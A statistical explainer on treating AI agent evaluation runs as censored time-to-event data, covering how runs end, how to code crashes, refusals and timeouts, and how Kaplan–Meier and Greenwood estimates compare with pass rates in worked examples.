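# Analysing AI agent evaluations as censored time-to-event data

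## What agent evaluations record and what survival analysis adds

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Evaluators test an agent on a set of tasks, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice server. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Evaluators usually report a pass rate, which is the share of runs that succeed before reaching a limit on time, money, steps or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

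Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen. Medical researchers use it to study the time until a patient dies or relapses, and engineers use it to study the time until a machine breaks. It is particularly useful when observation ends before the event happens. This is often the case in agent evaluations, because evaluators stop watching a run when it reaches a limit. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers began to analyse agent evaluations this way.

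### How a run works and how it ends

A run is a loop in which the model reads the conversation so far, including the task description and the results of earlier actions, and then either writes text or calls a tool, for example to run a terminal command. Software around the model executes the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the loop repeats. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues call this software the harness in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). In their experiments, where coding agents worked on scientific tasks, the loop ended when the agent called a "finish" tool with its answer or ran out of time.

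In other evaluations, a run can end in more ways. A run succeeds when the agent submits something that a scorer, such as a unit test, accepts. If the scorer rejects it, the run is usually over, though Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a setting that lets the agent try again. An agent may also give up. The budget may run out, and AISI's *Setting Limits* describes caps on clock time, working time (clock time minus waiting), messages, calls to the model, tokens and cost. Finally, a run may crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements, mentions that evaluators often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

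Agents often run out of budget. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and about 19% of 8,640 runs were still going when time ran out. The share varied widely by task, from under 5% on a set of astronomy questions to 38% on predicting how RNA molecules fold. Luck also affected whether a run finished. The team ran each configuration of the agent five times, and in 42% of configurations some runs finished and others did not.

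To get a pass rate, the evaluator turns these endings into ones and zeros. A success is a one, but evaluators differ on how to treat interrupted runs. Inspect still scores a run that hits a limit, though AISI notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect". *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that look for bugs in other code, counts unfinished runs as unsuccessful and keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator. Wiedmann and colleagues give unfinished runs no score and average over the rest.

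Imagine two agents that each make six runs at the same task, with a cap of 100,000 tokens. The numbers are invented.

| Run | Agent A: tokens | Agent A: ending | Agent B: tokens | Agent B: ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | solved | 40,000 | crash |
| 2 | 18,000 | wrong answer | 70,000 | solved |
| 3 | 25,000 | solved | 85,000 | solved |
| 4 | 30,000 | wrong answer | 95,000 | solved |
| 5 | 40,000 | solved | 100,000 | stopped at the cap |
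| 6 | 55,000 | gave up | 100,000 | stopped at the cap |

If the crash counts as a failure, both agents have a pass rate of 50%. But agent A either solved the task quickly or failed without being interrupted, while agent B was slow and two of its failures were interruptions. The pass rates alone don't show how these differences would affect scores under another budget. With a cap of 50,000 tokens, A would still have passed three runs out of six and B none. With a cap of 200,000, A's score would presumably stay the same, since none of its runs reached the old cap, while B could pass anywhere from three to five runs out of six. These estimates are approximate because an agent that knows its budget may behave differently under a new one.

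Evidence from real evaluations is mixed on whether agents stopped by a token cap would have succeeded with more budget. In the testing exercise behind *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit a cap of 2.5 million tokens on 19% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, but a substantially larger budget brought almost no further successes. By contrast, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved around 8% of the tasks in one of AISI's cyber suites only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. The two results are compatible, because the testing exercise capped its runs at 2.5 and 5 million tokens and so would have missed successes that late. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra budget than older ones. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a capped run would have failed with more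 budget, or that it was close to succeeding.

### Survival, hazard and runs at risk

Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem, because some patients are still alive and well when a cancer study ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, use a trial with 164 lung cancer patients as an example. Of the 86 patients who received radiotherapy alone, 70 relapsed (81%), compared with 54 of the 78 who also received chemotherapy (69%). Clark and colleagues call these proportions potentially misleading because they ignore how long the patients stayed in remission. They estimate that half of the radiotherapy group had relapsed by day 232, and half of the combined group by day 402. Engineers have the same problem with machines that are still working when a test ends, and *Prognostic modeling of predictive maintenance with survival analysis for mobile work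 equipment* applies the methods to maintenance records.

Leaving out everyone whose outcome is unknown can make predicted times too short. The tutorial *Survival and time-to-event* demonstrates this with data from a large health survey, in which 47,887 of 56,253 participants were still alive when follow-up ended. A model trained only on the 8,366 who had died predicted that 58.5% of the survivors would die earlier than the point they had already reached. An evaluator makes the same mistake by averaging token use over only the solved runs and treating the result as the number of tokens needed to solve the task. For agent B that average is about 83,000 tokens, but two of its other runs used well over that without solving the task.

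The remedy starts with a definition. Let T be the number of tokens after which a run would solve the task if nobody stopped it. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, use this quantity for agents, counting interactions rather than tokens, and set T to infinity when success would never come. The **survival function** is

S(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that a run has not yet solved the task after t tokens. The vocabulary is a bit unfortunate here. "Surviving" means still being stuck, so a curve that falls fast is good news, and 1 − S(t) is the chance of success within a budget of t. Also, some agents can't do some tasks at any price, so S(t) may level off above zero. Curves for human mortality eventually reach zero, given long enough follow-up.

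A cap at C tokens hides T whenever T is larger than C. What the evaluator sees is

X = min(T, C), with δ = 1 if T ≤ C and δ = 0 if T > C,

that is, where observation ended and whether it ended with a success. A run with δ = 0 is **right-censored**: T lies somewhere to the right of C, and nobody knows where. So B's fifth run enters the analysis as "T is more than 100,000" rather than as a failure. Standard methods assume that stopped runs had the same prospects as comparable runs that continued (independent censoring), and Clark and colleagues warn that the methods are not valid otherwise.

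The **runs at risk** at t are the ones that the evaluator is still watching and that were still unsolved just before t:

n(t) = the number of runs with X ≥ t.

Agent B starts with six at risk. The crash at 40,000 tokens removes one, leaving five when the first success comes at 70,000, four at 85,000 and three at 95,000.

The **hazard** is the rate at which successes arrive among runs still at risk. If the clock ticks in steps,

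h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

which is the probability of solving the task at step t, given that it was unsolved until then. On a clock as fine as tokens the hazard becomes a rate per token, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f is the probability density of T. To estimate the stepwise version, the analyst divides the number of successes at t by n(t). For agent B this gives 1/5, then 1/4, then 1/3, although each success is the same 1/6 of all its runs. Three successes are far too few to conclude that B's chances improved as it went along, but hazards are the right tool for that sort of question. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard estimate of S(t), also starts from these fractions.

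Agent A is harder to handle because its wrong answer at 18,000 tokens was a final submission, which ruled out a later success. Statisticians call such an ending a competing event. It needs a different treatment from a run that hit the cap, where observation ended before the agent could succeed or fail.

### Two clocks

So far, time has been measured on the spending clock, which counts the tokens, steps, minutes or dollars an agent spends. A run stopped at its cap is right-censored. The event is usually success, but it doesn't have to be. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and studies the first step at which an agent makes a "claim", which ends the run and counts as a failure in the analysis. Agents that never claim are right-censored at step 20.

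Much of the best-known work instead uses the task-length clock, which measures how long a skilled human would need for the task. METR estimates this human time for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs an agent six times on each, and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete.

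Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats METR's results as survival data. An agent survives until it fails, and S(t) is the chance that it gets through t minutes' worth of human work without a fatal error. The event is failure, so a falling curve is bad. Ord proposed that the failure rate is roughly constant per human-minute, which would give each agent a half-life.

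The data are different too. Suppose an agent solves a ten-minute task and a one-hour task but fails a four-hour one. Let T now be the point, in human minutes, at which the agent makes an error it can't recover from. The evaluator learns that T is more than 10 on the first task, more than 60 on the second, and at most 240 on the third. The pass/fail result doesn't show whether that error came in minute 3 or minute 230 of the four-hour task.

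Statisticians call observations like these **current-status data**. *A score test for comparing cross-sectional survival data* defines them as data that show only whether the event happened before a single monitoring time. For example, a surgeon who examines each patient once, three months after an operation, learns whether the cancer has returned but not when. Although the successes may resemble right-censored observations, these data lack the exact event times that ordinary right-censored data include, so an analyst can't count the runs at risk at each failure.

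Groeneboom (2025), in *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring*, gives the log-likelihood that an analyst maximises with such data. Write F(t) = 1 − S(t) for the probability of failing by t, and let δ be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Each run at length t then contributes

δ log F(t) + (1 − δ) log(1 − F(t)).

This is the same likelihood that logistic regression uses for any yes/no outcome. METR's logistic curve is therefore already a survival curve in form, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes it as S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off with task length. Calling the fit a survival analysis adds an interpretation and perhaps leads to a better choice of curve, but it adds no data beyond the pass/fail results and the task lengths. An analysis on the spending clock does add data,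 because it uses when each run ended, which the pass rate leaves out.

Current-status data also require many observations for a precise estimate. *Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid* (2012) notes that when monitoring times vary continuously, the usual estimate that assumes no formula for the curve improves only with the cube root of the number of observations. Halving its error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Fitting a two-parameter curve like METR's takes far fewer runs but requires assuming the curve's shape. As Zhao points out, horizon data never include one task at two lengths, so reading the curve as the course of a single long task requires assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task (the prefix assumption). More runs at the same lengths won't remove the need for this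 assumption.

METR's runs have token and time limits, and METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. If a cap interrupts a four-hour task and the evaluator records a failure, the data will imply that T is at most 240 minutes, which may be false. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to human time, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon for frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

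A time-to-event analysis may give better answers than a pass rate for quantities that depend on when runs ended, such as the chance of success at another budget or the number of tokens a solution typically takes. It may also do better when crashes or unequal caps cut some runs short. If all runs had the same cap and each ended either in success or at the cap, the two methods give the same answer for success within that cap, because the survival estimate at the cap is exactly one minus the pass rate.

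## Deciding which runs count as solved, failed or unfinished

Before estimating anything, an evaluator has to reduce each run's log to a time and a code. The code records whether the event happened, another ending ruled it out (a competing event), or observation stopped first (censoring). The evaluator may also have to exclude some runs. Most endings are easy to code, but crashes, refusals and unreadable output are not. In one evaluation described below, a model scores 52% or 97% depending on how the evaluator handles one kind of error.

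### Choosing the event and the clock

"Solving the task" is too vague to serve as an event. It could mean when the agent submits a solution that passes the scorer's tests, or when its files would first pass them. These moments can be far apart, and some agents never submit. The choice of event also determines how the evaluator should code other outcomes. For example, a wrong final answer is a competing event in a study of time to success, but the event of interest in a study of time to failure.

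The evaluator should measure time in whatever unit the question is about, and preferably in the unit that the budget limits. If the budget is in tokens but the evaluator counts time in tool calls, agents that write long replies will reach the budget after fewer calls than the others. If long replies are a sign of trouble, the runs cut off after fewer calls were less likely to go on to solve the task than the runs that continued. Counting time in tokens removes this problem because the budget then cuts off every unfinished run at the same time.

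Several limits often apply at once. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on synthetic office tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. An agent could write at most 1,024 tokens in one reply and use at most 128,000 tokens in total. It could also make at most two more tool calls than the shortest correct solution needs. When several limits apply, an evaluator should log the tokens, calls and minutes each run used, and which limit, if any, ended it.

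### When a stop counts as censoring

As before, T is the time at which a run would solve the task if nobody stopped it. Let C now be the time at which anything other than the agent would stop the run, and x the task. Censoring is **independent** if, for every t,

P(T = t | T ≥ t, C ≥ t, x) = P(T = t | T ≥ t, x).

The left-hand side is the hazard among the runs the evaluator is still watching. The right-hand side is the hazard the evaluator wants to know, which is what it would be if nobody had stopped any runs at this task. If the two are equal, stopping runs loses information but doesn't bias the estimate. If they differ, the censoring is **informative** and the standard estimates are wrong.

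A budget fixed in advance usually passes this test, because C is then the same for every run at the task and can't depend on how a run is going. Budgets may differ between tasks, as Xu and colleagues' call limits do, but then the analysis has to account for the task. If harder tasks have bigger budgets and the evaluator pools runs from all tasks, the runs still under observation late on will mostly be runs at hard tasks.

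If an operator kills runs because they look hopeless, coding those runs as censored can overstate the chance of success. Suppose ten runs attempt the same task and, left alone, five would solve it at 80,000 tokens and five never would. At 50,000 tokens the operator reads the logs and kills four of the five stuck runs. Six runs are then at risk at 80,000 tokens, and five of them succeed. If the evaluator codes the killed runs as censored, the estimated chance of success is 5/6, or 83%, but the true figure is 50%. If the operator had picked four of the ten runs at random, the estimate would have averaged 50%.

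Counting the killed runs as failures gives the right answer here only because the operator judged all four correctly. An evaluator who can't be sure of that can report a range, here from 50%, if all four would have failed, to 90%, if all four would have succeeded.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, state the assumption explicitly for agents. They study how to grade an agent's forecasts of its own success when some runs never reach an outcome, and they set two conditions on stopping. Given the task, the stopping time must be independent of when the outcome would have become clear. Given everything that happened in the run so far, its stopping must give no further information about the outcome. They conclude that fixed step and compute budgets meet these conditions, but a monitor that stops runs because they seem likely to fail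 does not.

A monitor that reads only the transcript can still meet the second condition, which makes a correction possible. The evaluator can let a random share of the flagged runs continue and give each of them extra weight to represent the flagged runs that the monitor stopped. This is a form of inverse probability of censoring weighting, which Raghu and colleagues suggest for informative stops. It won't work if the monitor stops every flagged run, because then nobody sees how such runs turn out.

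To see how censored runs would have ended, Raghu and colleagues resumed 87 runs that had hit a seven-step limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They resumed each run up to ten times. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded, but about two-thirds of the runs had no successful continuation.

### A coding table

The table below assumes that the event is the agent producing work that passes the scorer's tests, and that the clock and the main budget both count tokens.

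| How the run ends | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer accepts the agent's submission | Event | The log shows when it happened |
| The scorer rejects a final submission | Competing event | The rules allow no later success |
| The agent gives up or finishes without an answer | Competing event | The agent ended the run, not the budget |
| The agent refuses the task | Competing event | The refusal is the agent's behaviour and depends on the task |
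| The harness can't read the agent's output | Competing event, unless the interface is at fault | Malformed output often goes with trouble on the task |
| One reply exceeds its own length limit | Competing event | The agent's behaviour determines when this stop comes |
| The run reaches a token budget fixed in advance | Censored at the budget | Every run at the task stops there, whatever its prospects |
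| The harness stops a run that can no longer succeed within its limit | Censored at the limit, not at the stop | Success before the limit was impossible, so T must be later |
| Time runs out and the work fails the tests | Censored, if speed is unrelated to prospects | Speed determines how many tokens fit into the time |
| Time runs out and the work passes the tests | Event, at an unknown time before the limit | The agent had a working solution but hadn't submitted it |
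| An operator or monitor stops a run that looks hopeless | Report a range, or use weights | The stop depends on the run's prospects |
| A server or network fails partway through | Censored at the failure | The cause lies outside the run |
| The agent's own actions crash the environment | Competing event | The agent caused the ending |
| The setup fails before the agent acts | Excluded and restarted | The run holds no information about the agent |

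A run can fit two rows, for example if it exceeds its token budget in the same reply that gives a wrong answer. The evaluator needs to set a rule for such runs before looking at the results. Xu and colleagues check first for a reply over the length limit, then for an exhausted budget, and only later for a wrong conclusion, so they attribute every ambiguous failure to a limit.

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating survival models, argues that researchers should state the censoring assumptions they are willing to defend. For agents, a good way to do that is to publish the number of runs in each row, so that readers who disagree with how a row is coded can recode it and recompute the result.

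### Malformed output

Raghu and colleagues studied 500 agent runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of these, 163 reached an outcome, 145 hit the 30-step limit, and 192 ended because the harness couldn't parse the agent's output. They treated the runs that hit the step limit as censored and excluded the parser failures, reasoning that an agent that writes malformed output is probably struggling with the task or its tools.

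They also measured how much this decision matters. Their score measures forecast accuracy, and values closer to zero are better. It was −0.816 on the completed runs alone and −0.657 with the step-limit stops included. Treating the parser failures as censored too would have raised it by about another 0.04. That is a small change for 192 extra runs, but it reflects forecast quality and is little guide to how a success rate would change. This version of the score also counts all the added runs as failures, which is an approximation because some of the resumed HotpotQA runs succeeded.

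Exclusion makes sense for grading forecasts, but it is a poor choice for estimating how often an agent succeeds. It would remove 38% of the WebShop runs, and the agent didn't finish the task in any of them. Anyone using the same model and harness would encounter those failures too. If the harness normally ends a run when the output is unreadable, that output rules out success, and the evaluator should code it as a competing event.

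The exception is an interface that can't parse usable output. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, gave one coding model a set of simple function-calling problems and changed only the adapter that formats the tool descriptions and extracts tool calls from the model's text. The score went from 0.00 to 0.96. With the first adapter, 166 of 200 responses in their tests contained recognisable calls, yet the server reported none. Wang and Sang call this censoring, but it isn't right-censoring, because the model made the calls and the harness didn't detect them. Evaluators should fix the adapter and rerun the evaluation. To catch such cases, they should keep the raw text of replies and read some of it before attributing a failure to the agent.

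Excluding such runs is second best. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, an audit by Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), illustrates why. In one task, agents answered chemistry questions by looking up molecular energies. With the model gpt-oss-20b, the server often returned tool calls as plain text instead of passing them on. On the version of the task with reliable tools, the model scores 52% if those runs count as failures and 97% if they are excluded. The 52% includes failures caused by the server. But the 97% may be too high, because the fault appeared when the model requested several lookups in one turn, and questions that need several lookups are probably harder than average.

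Sometimes it isn't clear whether the model or the surrounding software caused a run to fail. In the same audit, 34% of one Mistral model's runs on arithmetic problems ended in a server error, nearly always after the model replied in prose when the harness required a tool call. Adeniji and colleagues attribute these errors to the harness and the server and exclude the runs. An evaluator who wants to measure how well the whole system performs could just as reasonably count them as failures.

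### Refusals and crashes

Refusals now account for a noticeable share of errors in some evaluations. In version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output limit. The maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals. Removing them makes the benchmark a cleaner measure of skill, but the scores no longer show whether an agent would do those tasks.

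If a task stays in the analysis, coding refusals as censored assumes that the runs in which the agent refused would have been as likely to succeed as the runs in which it tried. If an agent always refuses a task, there are no attempted runs to compare with. Coding refusals as a competing event is safer. An evaluator who wants to measure skill alone can report refusals separately.

A server failure partway through a run normally counts as censoring. Excluding the runs that crashed would leave too many quick runs in the sample, because a run that needs six hours has more chances to meet a failure than one that needs ten minutes. Censoring keeps each run among the runs at risk until it crashes, so the time before the crash still counts.

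In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) broke down the results of Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the benchmark, using only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. They excluded the other runs, roughly 27% of the total, which had failed because of problems such as crashed test environments, interrupted model providers and login errors. Their breakdown applies to the excluded runs only if the chance of such a failure didn't depend on the task or the agent's progress.

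Crashes can depend on the task. Buchanan and colleagues found tasks in version 2.0 whose memory limits were so tight that even the reference solution could hit them. They also report that the company Z.ai repaired the test environments, for example by adding a package whose absence had crashed the agent. According to Z.ai, these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Runs that fail for such reasons need to be repeated on a repaired task, because no choice of label can make up for a crash that hits every serious attempt.

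### Timeouts, including the ones that pass

A wall-clock limit is fixed in advance, so it is an ordinary budget when time is measured in minutes. When time is measured in tokens, the limit stops each run at a different token count, depending on how fast the server produces tokens and how long the agent's commands take. If the speed varies only because other customers are using the server, the censoring is still independent. It becomes informative if, for example, agents that are on the right track start a long computation and run out of time while waiting for it.

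Speed also affects comparisons between agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, timeouts made up more than half of all failed runs, but the share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Different models ran in each harness, so these figures don't isolate the harness's effect. However, Buchanan and colleagues found that longer time limits closed most of a gap between two harnesses running the same model, which suggests that the gap was largely due to speed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids most of this problem by giving every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely time out.

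Some runs that time out are successes. Terminal-Bench grades the work as the agent left it when time ran out, and Buchanan and colleagues report that 11.8% of the timed-out runs they graded passed. Standard right-censoring can't represent the runs that passed, because it assumes T > C for every run that reaches the limit C. In these runs the agent had a working solution by the limit but hadn't stopped, perhaps because it was still checking its work. T is therefore at most C, although the log doesn't show when the work first became good enough to pass.

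If the evaluator codes every timeout as unsolved, it miscounts about 12 successes for every 100 timeouts. The survival estimate at the time limit then no longer equals one minus the pass rate, even if all other runs ended in success. Recording these successes as occurring at the limit restores the equality, but it makes the agent look slower than it was and understates its chance of success under smaller budgets. It is better to save copies of the agent's files at intervals and test them afterwards, which narrows down when the work first passed. If the event is defined as an accepted submission instead, these runs are unfinished at the limit, but the pass rate and the survival curve then measure different things.

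### How much the codes change the results

Of 20,408 runs that Xu and colleagues graded exactly, 3,725 failed, and harness limits ended 91.5% of the failed runs. Coding all of these as censored would be a mistake. The next table applies the rules above to their counts.

| How the failed run ended | Runs | Code |
|---|---|---|
| One reply exceeded 1,024 tokens | 1,068 | Competing event |
| The run exceeded its token budget or call limit | 1,863 | Censored |
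| The harness stopped it because success had become impossible | 477 | Censored at the call limit |
| The agent reached a wrong conclusion | 204 | Competing event |
| The run broke another rule | 113 | Competing event |

Under this coding, 63% of the failures are censored. The figure is rough because the second row combines a token limit with a call limit, and an analyst would have to choose tokens or calls as the clock and check whether censoring by the other limit is independent. Over-long replies are competing events only for the agent as configured, since a higher reply limit would let many of those runs continue. In most runs that ended with an over-long reply, the agent had not yet called a tool.

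The experiment's design also helps explain why so many failures ended at a limit. Runs had only two spare tool calls, and 896 of the failures come from tests that needed at least 30 calls, where nearly every run used up its tokens. In a core part of the experiment without those tests, 86.9% of failures still ended at a limit. Budgets this tight are unusual, so the share may well be much lower in other benchmarks.

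A broad category can obscure how runs ended, as Adeniji and colleagues' audit shows. They gave the model nemotron-3-ultra a set of 30 arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results, and ran the set 18 times under different limits and random seeds. The model missed the problem in 71 of the 540 runs, and 59 of those runs fell into a category for runs that didn't finish. That category includes both runs that hit the step limit, which are censored, and runs in which the model stopped without answering, which are competing events.

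In a larger test with 1,000 runs, the audit gives separate counts for the same model. The model answered 831 problems correctly, hit the step limit in 79 runs and stopped without an answer in 49. Its score is 83.1% if all these unfinished runs count as failures and 95.3% if they are excluded. If all 79 runs that hit the step limit had gone on to succeed, the model would have solved 910 problems, or 91.0%. The 95.3% is higher than raising the step limit could have achieved because it also excludes the 49 runs that the model ended itself.

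## Estimating the chance of success within a given budget

Once every run has a time and a code, an evaluator can estimate how likely an agent is to solve a task within t tokens, for any t up to the largest cap. The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates the survival function S(t), and 1 − S(t) is the chance of success within t tokens. It works when every run ends in success or censoring. If some runs end in competing events, such as wrong answers, the evaluator needs a different estimator.

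### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the token counts at which at least one run succeeded, in increasing order. A run that is still unsolved after t tokens must have passed every success time up to t without succeeding. Its chance of passing tᵢ, given that it was unsolved until then, is one minus the hazard at tᵢ. Multiplying these chances gives

S(t) = ∏ (1 − h(tᵢ)), over all tᵢ ≤ t.

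The hazards are unknown, but the runs at risk provide an estimate of each. If nᵢ runs are at risk at tᵢ and dᵢ of them succeed, the likelihood of a hazard h is proportional to h^dᵢ (1 − h)^(nᵢ − dᵢ), just as for nᵢ tosses of a biased coin. This is largest at h = dᵢ/nᵢ. Substituting that value gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (nᵢ − dᵢ)/nᵢ, over all tᵢ ≤ t.

A censored run doesn't add a factor of its own, but it counts in nᵢ until its observation ends. If one run succeeds at exactly the token count where another is censored, the censored run by convention still counts as at risk.

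Suppose an agent makes ten runs at a task, each capped at 10 million tokens. Four succeed, after 1, 2, 4 and 7 million tokens. A fault outside the agent stops two runs at 3 million, and the other four reach the cap.

| Tokens (millions) | Runs at risk | Successes | Factor | Ŝ | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.800 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.667 | 33.3% |
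| 7 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.533 | 46.7% |

Eight runs are unsolved after the success at 2 million tokens, but the fault leaves only six at risk at 4 million. The estimated chance of success within 10 million tokens is 46.7%.

Counting the two interrupted runs as failures gives 4/10, or 40%, which is too low unless both would have failed. Dropping them gives 4/8, or 50%, which tends to be too high because interruptions affect slow runs more often.

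The Kaplan–Meier figure lies in between because it uses the six runs that also passed 3 million tokens unsolved. Two of those six went on to succeed, so each interrupted run counts as a third of a success, which gives (4 + 2/3)/10, or 46.7%. This is reasonable if the censoring is independent. Otherwise, 40% may be closer to the truth.

### Greenwood's formula

Greenwood's formula, from 1926, gives an approximate variance for the estimate. An estimated hazard dᵢ/nᵢ is a proportion, so its variance is about h(1 − h)/nᵢ. It is easier to work with the logarithm of Ŝ, which is a sum of terms log(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ). A small error in the hazard changes such a term by about 1/(1 − h) times as much, so the term's variance is about h/(nᵢ(1 − h)). Putting dᵢ/nᵢ in place of h turns this into dᵢ/(nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)). Errors at different success times are roughly uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Converting back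 from the logarithm multiplies the total by Ŝ²:

Var(Ŝ(t)) ≈ Ŝ(t)² × Σ dᵢ/(nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)), over all tᵢ ≤ t.

Wellner (2010), in *Notes on Greenwood's Variance Estimator for the Kaplan-Meier Estimator*, also uses a binomial likelihood to motivate the formula. He assumes that event times are independent of censoring times and that observations are independent of each other. Agent evaluations often violate the second assumption because several runs share a task.

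In the example, the sum is 1/90 + 1/72 + 1/30 + 1/20 = 0.108. Multiplying by 0.533² gives a variance of 0.031 and a standard error of about 17.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 12% to 81%. With ten runs, this uncertainty is much larger than the differences between the three estimates of 40%, 46.7% and 50%. More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but not the bias from counting interruptions as failures or dropping them. The choice of method therefore matters most in large evaluations.

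Intervals of this kind can include impossible values. The example's interval at 1 million tokens runs from −9% to 29%. Many analysts instead compute the interval for log(−log Ŝ) and convert it back, which gives 1.5% to 53% at 1 million tokens and 20% to 83% at the cap.

### When the estimate equals the pass rate

Suppose N runs all have the same cap C, and none stops early for any reason other than success. Before the cap, a run can then leave the set at risk only by succeeding, so the number at risk at each success time is the previous number minus the previous successes: nᵢ₊₁ = nᵢ − dᵢ. Each numerator in the Kaplan–Meier product cancels the next denominator. If t_k is the last success time up to t, what remains is

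Ŝ(t) = (n_k − d_k)/N.

Ŝ(t) is the share of runs still unsolved after t tokens, so 1 − Ŝ(t) is the share solved by then. At the token cap, 1 − Ŝ(t) equals the pass rate.

*Too much information* (2022), a study of how long programs take to solve logical formulas, notes the same equality for data without censoring. The equality also holds when all runs share a cap, because the cap removes runs only after the last observable success. Greenwood's formula then reduces to Ŝ(1 − Ŝ)/N, the ordinary variance of a proportion, because each term dᵢ/(nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)) equals 1/(nᵢ − dᵢ) − 1/nᵢ and the intermediate terms in the sum cancel. If the two interrupted runs in the example had continued to the cap without success, both methods would have given 40%, with the same standard error.

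If all runs have the same cap and none are interrupted, survival analysis doesn't improve the estimated success rate at the cap. It does add the rest of the curve to that single pass rate, but a running count of successes would give the same curve. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports Kaplan–Meier curves for episodes that all had a 20-step limit. At each step, the curve equals one minus the share of agents that had made a claim by then.

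The curve can still be useful, because models with the same pass rate at the cap can differ in speed. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on writing solvers for 81 optimisation problems, with up to ten attempts per problem. When each retry started afresh, nine models solved every problem within ten attempts. Among these nine, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took an average of 21.5 seconds of agent time per problem, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took 228.2 seconds.

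The curve also gives the average number of tokens a run uses before it succeeds or reaches the cap. This average is the area under Ŝ up to the cap, called the restricted mean survival time. In the ten-run example, it is 1 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.667 + 3 × 0.533, or 7.1 million tokens.

### When the two differ

The equality fails when observation ends earlier for some unsolved runs than for others. This happens when outside interruptions cut runs short, as in the ten-run example, or when runs have unequal caps.

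Unequal caps often arise when an evaluator pools experiments. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at a task with a cap of 2 million tokens, then ten more with a cap of 10 million. Two of the first ten succeed. Of the later ten, four succeed within 2 million tokens and three more before 10 million. The pooled pass rate is 9/20, or 45%, but it mixes two budgets and so doesn't estimate success under either. The later ten runs alone give an estimate of 70% for success within 10 million tokens.

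Kaplan–Meier uses all 20 runs up to 2 million tokens. Six of them succeed, so Ŝ falls to 0.7. After that, only the six unsolved long-cap runs are at risk. Three of them succeed, which halves Ŝ to 0.35, so the estimated chance of success within 10 million tokens is 65%. This is lower than 70% because the short-cap runs succeeded less often in the first 2 million tokens, which suggests that the long-cap runs were a bit lucky early on.

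Pooling runs is safe only if their caps are unrelated to the agent's chance of success, which is doubtful when caps differ between tasks. For example, if an analyst pooled all the benchmarks that Raghu and colleagues used into one curve, every run still at risk after step 30 would come from Tau2-Bench, a set of conversational tasks with a 50-step limit.

Caps can also be the same for every problem when measured in attempts but differ when measured in seconds or tokens. Cheng and colleagues keep all 81 problems in the denominator at every budget. Their curve matches Kaplan–Meier when the budget is measured in attempts, because the cap is ten for every problem. The match is no longer exact for seconds or tokens, because the tenth attempt ends at a different point for each problem. This makes little difference in their data, since only 9 of 972 model-problem pairs were still unsolved after ten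 fresh attempts.

Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length under a Context Window*, tested the estimator on data with unequal caps and known true reply lengths. A model's context window is the number of tokens that the prompt and the reply share, so a longer prompt leaves less room for the reply. Nagpal treated the last reply in each stored chatbot conversation as the model's output and pretended that the window held only 512 tokens. The event was the end of the reply, and a reply that didn't fit was censored when the window filled up. The aim was to estimate the share of replies no longer than 256 tokens.

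| Method | Estimate, training split | Estimate, test split |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 48.0% | 46.6% |
| Treating cut-off replies as complete | 52.7% | 59.8% |
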